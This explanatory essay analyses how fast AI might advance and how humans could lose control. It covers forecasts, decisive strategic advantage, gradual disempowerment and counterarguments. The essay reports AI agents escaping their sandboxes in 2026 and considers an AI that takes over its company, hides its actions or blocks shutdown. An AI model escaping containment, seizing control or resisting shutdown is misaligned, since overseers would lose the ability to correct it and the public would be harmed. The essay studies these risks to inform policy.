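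*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is unusual in making predictions detailed enough to check. The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. After METR's report, Mowshowitz judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. His judgment rests mainly on one company's rate of improvement, whereas the AI Futures Project assessed many predictions over a year.

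Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the rate may not keep doubling. If Anthropic continues at twice its old speed, it will make six years of progress at the old rate in the next three years. If its speed instead doubles each year, from two to four to eight times the old speed, it will make fourteen years of progress in that time. Both paths begin with a year at twice the old speed, which is all that METR has measured so far.

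## Could gradual progress still end human control suddenly?

AI improves gradually on both of these paths, but people could still lose control abruptly. A smooth change can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. For example, whether a company replaces its staff may depend less on exactly how good AI is than on whether it costs less than the staff.

### When AI becomes cheaper than people

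Suppose an AI system can do a job but costs three times as much as a human worker, and its cost falls tenfold a year. It would cost the same as the worker in less than six months, and a third as much in eleven and a half months. Hardly any employer would switch at the start of the year, but most would want to by the end. If the cost only halved each year, the fall from three times the worker's cost to a third of it would take a little over three years.

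The threshold would be less sharp across a whole economy, because some jobs are much harder to automate than others. If AI had to become a hundred times cheaper to compete in the last job than in the first, and its price kept falling tenfold a year, it would reach the last job two years after the first. Companies would also need time to reorganise, as they did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors.

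Wages might rise until shortly before they collapse, so a government that used them to judge the effects of AI might get no warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. One explanation is that cheap machine work initially makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, much as cheap bricks create work for bricklayers. Eventually too few of these tasks remain for everyone who needs a job, and people have to compete with machines on price.

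### What outsiders can see

Progress can also look sudden because a company reveals it late. Anthropic published a 245-page description of its Mythos model but judged it too dangerous for public release, according to TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #192* that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 before outsiders could use it. The model was apparently a large improvement on one only weeks old. People at least knew these models existed, but they had to rely on the developers' own tests.

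When progress is faster, the same delay in releasing a model leaves the public further behind. If some measure of ability doubles every four months and a company keeps its models private for eight months, its best model will score four times as high on that measure as anything the public has seen. If the doubling time falls to two months, it will score sixteen times as high. The release would look like a jump to everyone outside the company.

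Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and think AI companies could measure it far more reliably than outsiders could infer it from indirect evidence. But a company that published figures on this alone might help its competitors or attract regulation, so the researchers suggest that companies agree on common measures. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In their scenario, the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither feels forced to race.

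### Can a small lead become decisive?

A hidden lead is most dangerous if its owner can use it to take over. A *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. People usually associate it with a sudden takeoff, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could also produce one. By "slow" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He later improved the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

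1. For much of history, a power whose technology was 30 years ahead of its rivals' probably couldn't have conquered the world. Since the Industrial Revolution, it plausibly could.
2. So the faster technology advances, the shorter the lead a conqueror needs. In a slow takeoff, between four months and three years might be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common today.
4. The leading project would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years.

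The fourth step depends on several opposing factors.

| Lengthens the lead | Shortens the lead |
|---|---|
| Keeping discoveries secret | Losing the income from selling them |
| Lobbying for rules that hold back competitors | Spies, hackers, leaks and defecting staff |
| Attracting talent and investment | Faster progress by everyone |
| Gaining users, who supply more data | |

Kokotajlo's original argument had not accounted for everyone's progress speeding up, and he came to think this was a serious mistake. Suppose a company has 30 secret discoveries and its nearest rival makes 10 a month, so the company is three months ahead. If publicly available ideas then make everyone's research ten times as fast, the rival needs only nine days to make 30 discoveries. The company would need 300 secrets to stay three months ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he stood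 by the second step.

The lead shrinks in this example because the extra speed comes from ideas that everyone can use. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds.

For AI that improves itself, a constant lead in time could become very valuable. Suppose that *r* is 2 in the earlier growth equation, the first doubling takes a year, and a rival stays three months behind. After one year, the leader's AI is 25 percent better than the rival's. It is twice as good after 21 months and three times as good about six weeks later.

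*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a school of thought that expects this kind of growing gap to become impossible to close. Its supporters think the leader could then develop weapons that disarm its opponents cheaply and at little risk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse arguments like his from a long-running podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, not in their values, so evidence could settle some of the dispute.

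The evidence so far mostly favours LeCun. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. Google's Carbon had led another index a few weeks earlier. Secrets are also hard to keep. In October, security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' software. But public scores can't rule out a larger lead among unreleased models. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

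If some country or company did pull steadily ahead, the balance of power might change only at the end. Suppose a country faces 300 nuclear warheads. A defence that stops 90 percent of them lets 30 through, and one that stops 99 percent lets three through, so the country's leaders still have strong reason to avoid a war. A defence that stops 99.9 percent would probably let none through. Each improvement cuts the number of warheads that get through by a factor of ten, but only the last is likely to change what the leaders dare to do.

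A company might gain control of a country without winning a war. Christiano accepts that a major nation could gain a decisive advantage but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company that takes over the American government through lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company.

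### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the term *gradual disempowerment* for this, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. The researchers think this dependence does more than votes and boycotts to keep these systems serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

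In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses therefore have to employ people and make things people want. If AI does the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers more dependent on AI.

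Dependence on people also limits how harmful a culture can become. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to die out with them. It could survive much longer if AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

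Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that drew its income from AI companies and used AI for policing might need its citizens even less.

Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, and would have less power to object if it treated them badly. In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but lose influence. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

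"Gradual" describes how control is lost and doesn't imply that the loss would take long. Woodhouse reports in *The Slow Way* that David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects the process to take about five years. The Neanderthals' displacement took thousands of years.

Human control could also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A country might let AI run its power grid and food deliveries for years without trouble, and discover only during a major failure that nobody remembers how to run them by hand.

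### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios are passive, and that the scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that make them better. People often fight back when new technology threatens their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

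Jedlička suggests that society might change abruptly even if AI doesn't. In a bank run, customers who expect the bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect superhuman AI might react strongly enough to redirect or stop its development before it arrives. He calls this a *social singularity*. He doesn't claim to know how it would turn out, since a government could suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order.

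This is a good objection to any forecast in which nobody resists, but the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance is likely to be most effective early, when people have the least reason to be alarmed. Differences between countries may not help much if cautious countries fear falling behind.

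The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its workers. Strong institutions might likewise survive, at least for a time, if the state came to depend less on its citizens.

People have noticed the danger. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes a dispute in November 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of letting AI take power. Critics accused Anthropic of planning for this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Mowshowitz himself thought the company had no plan.

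### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect neither a takeover nor a drift into powerlessness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They argue that inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products each happen at different speeds, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Meanwhile, a growing share of people's work would be controlling AI.

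Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. They want governments to make society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present this as the most likely outcome, not a certainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to this view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their list of later essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May 2025 arguing that no threshold in AI's capabilities will lead to sudden effects, and one from August 2026 that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again said that bottlenecks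 between better AI and its effects would stretch the transformation over decades, not months or years.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and law firms will change more slowly than AI does. But slow adoption offers much less protection when the first users are the AI companies. They can use a new model in their research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers or regulators.

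### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at the leading companies reached external computer systems without permission. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents by early September in which agents escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person and obscures more important issues. The incidents led more researchers to call for a slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved a planned release.

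Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. These incidents count against that, because the agents got out before any customer had used them. But the outcome fits their expectation that people will find and correct failures. The agents did not gain lasting control of anything, and the companies were able to stop their own work.

So gradual progress can bring a usable warning. AI that was too weak to take over still alarmed OpenAI enough that it gave up time and money. But the response was voluntary, and OpenAI decided when to resume. By 19 November it had released two newer models and let in evaluators whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". Google and Anthropic had also released new models that autumn. If AI ability doubles every four months, a company that pauses alone for two months will see its rivals' models improve by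 about 40 percent, which gives every company a reason not to pause alone.

People also discovered these escapes and could still shut the agents down, so the incidents provide no evidence about how well anyone would respond to an AI that could hide its actions or prevent people from switching it off. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an incident, because people would authorise every step.

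Warnings about that would have to come from other measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions it makes. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They want governments to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

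In November, OpenAI published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during their initial training. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using this measure to pace AI development. Such figures would be hard to get without the companies' cooperation, but they don't cover what models learn in later training or how much people have come to rely on the models.
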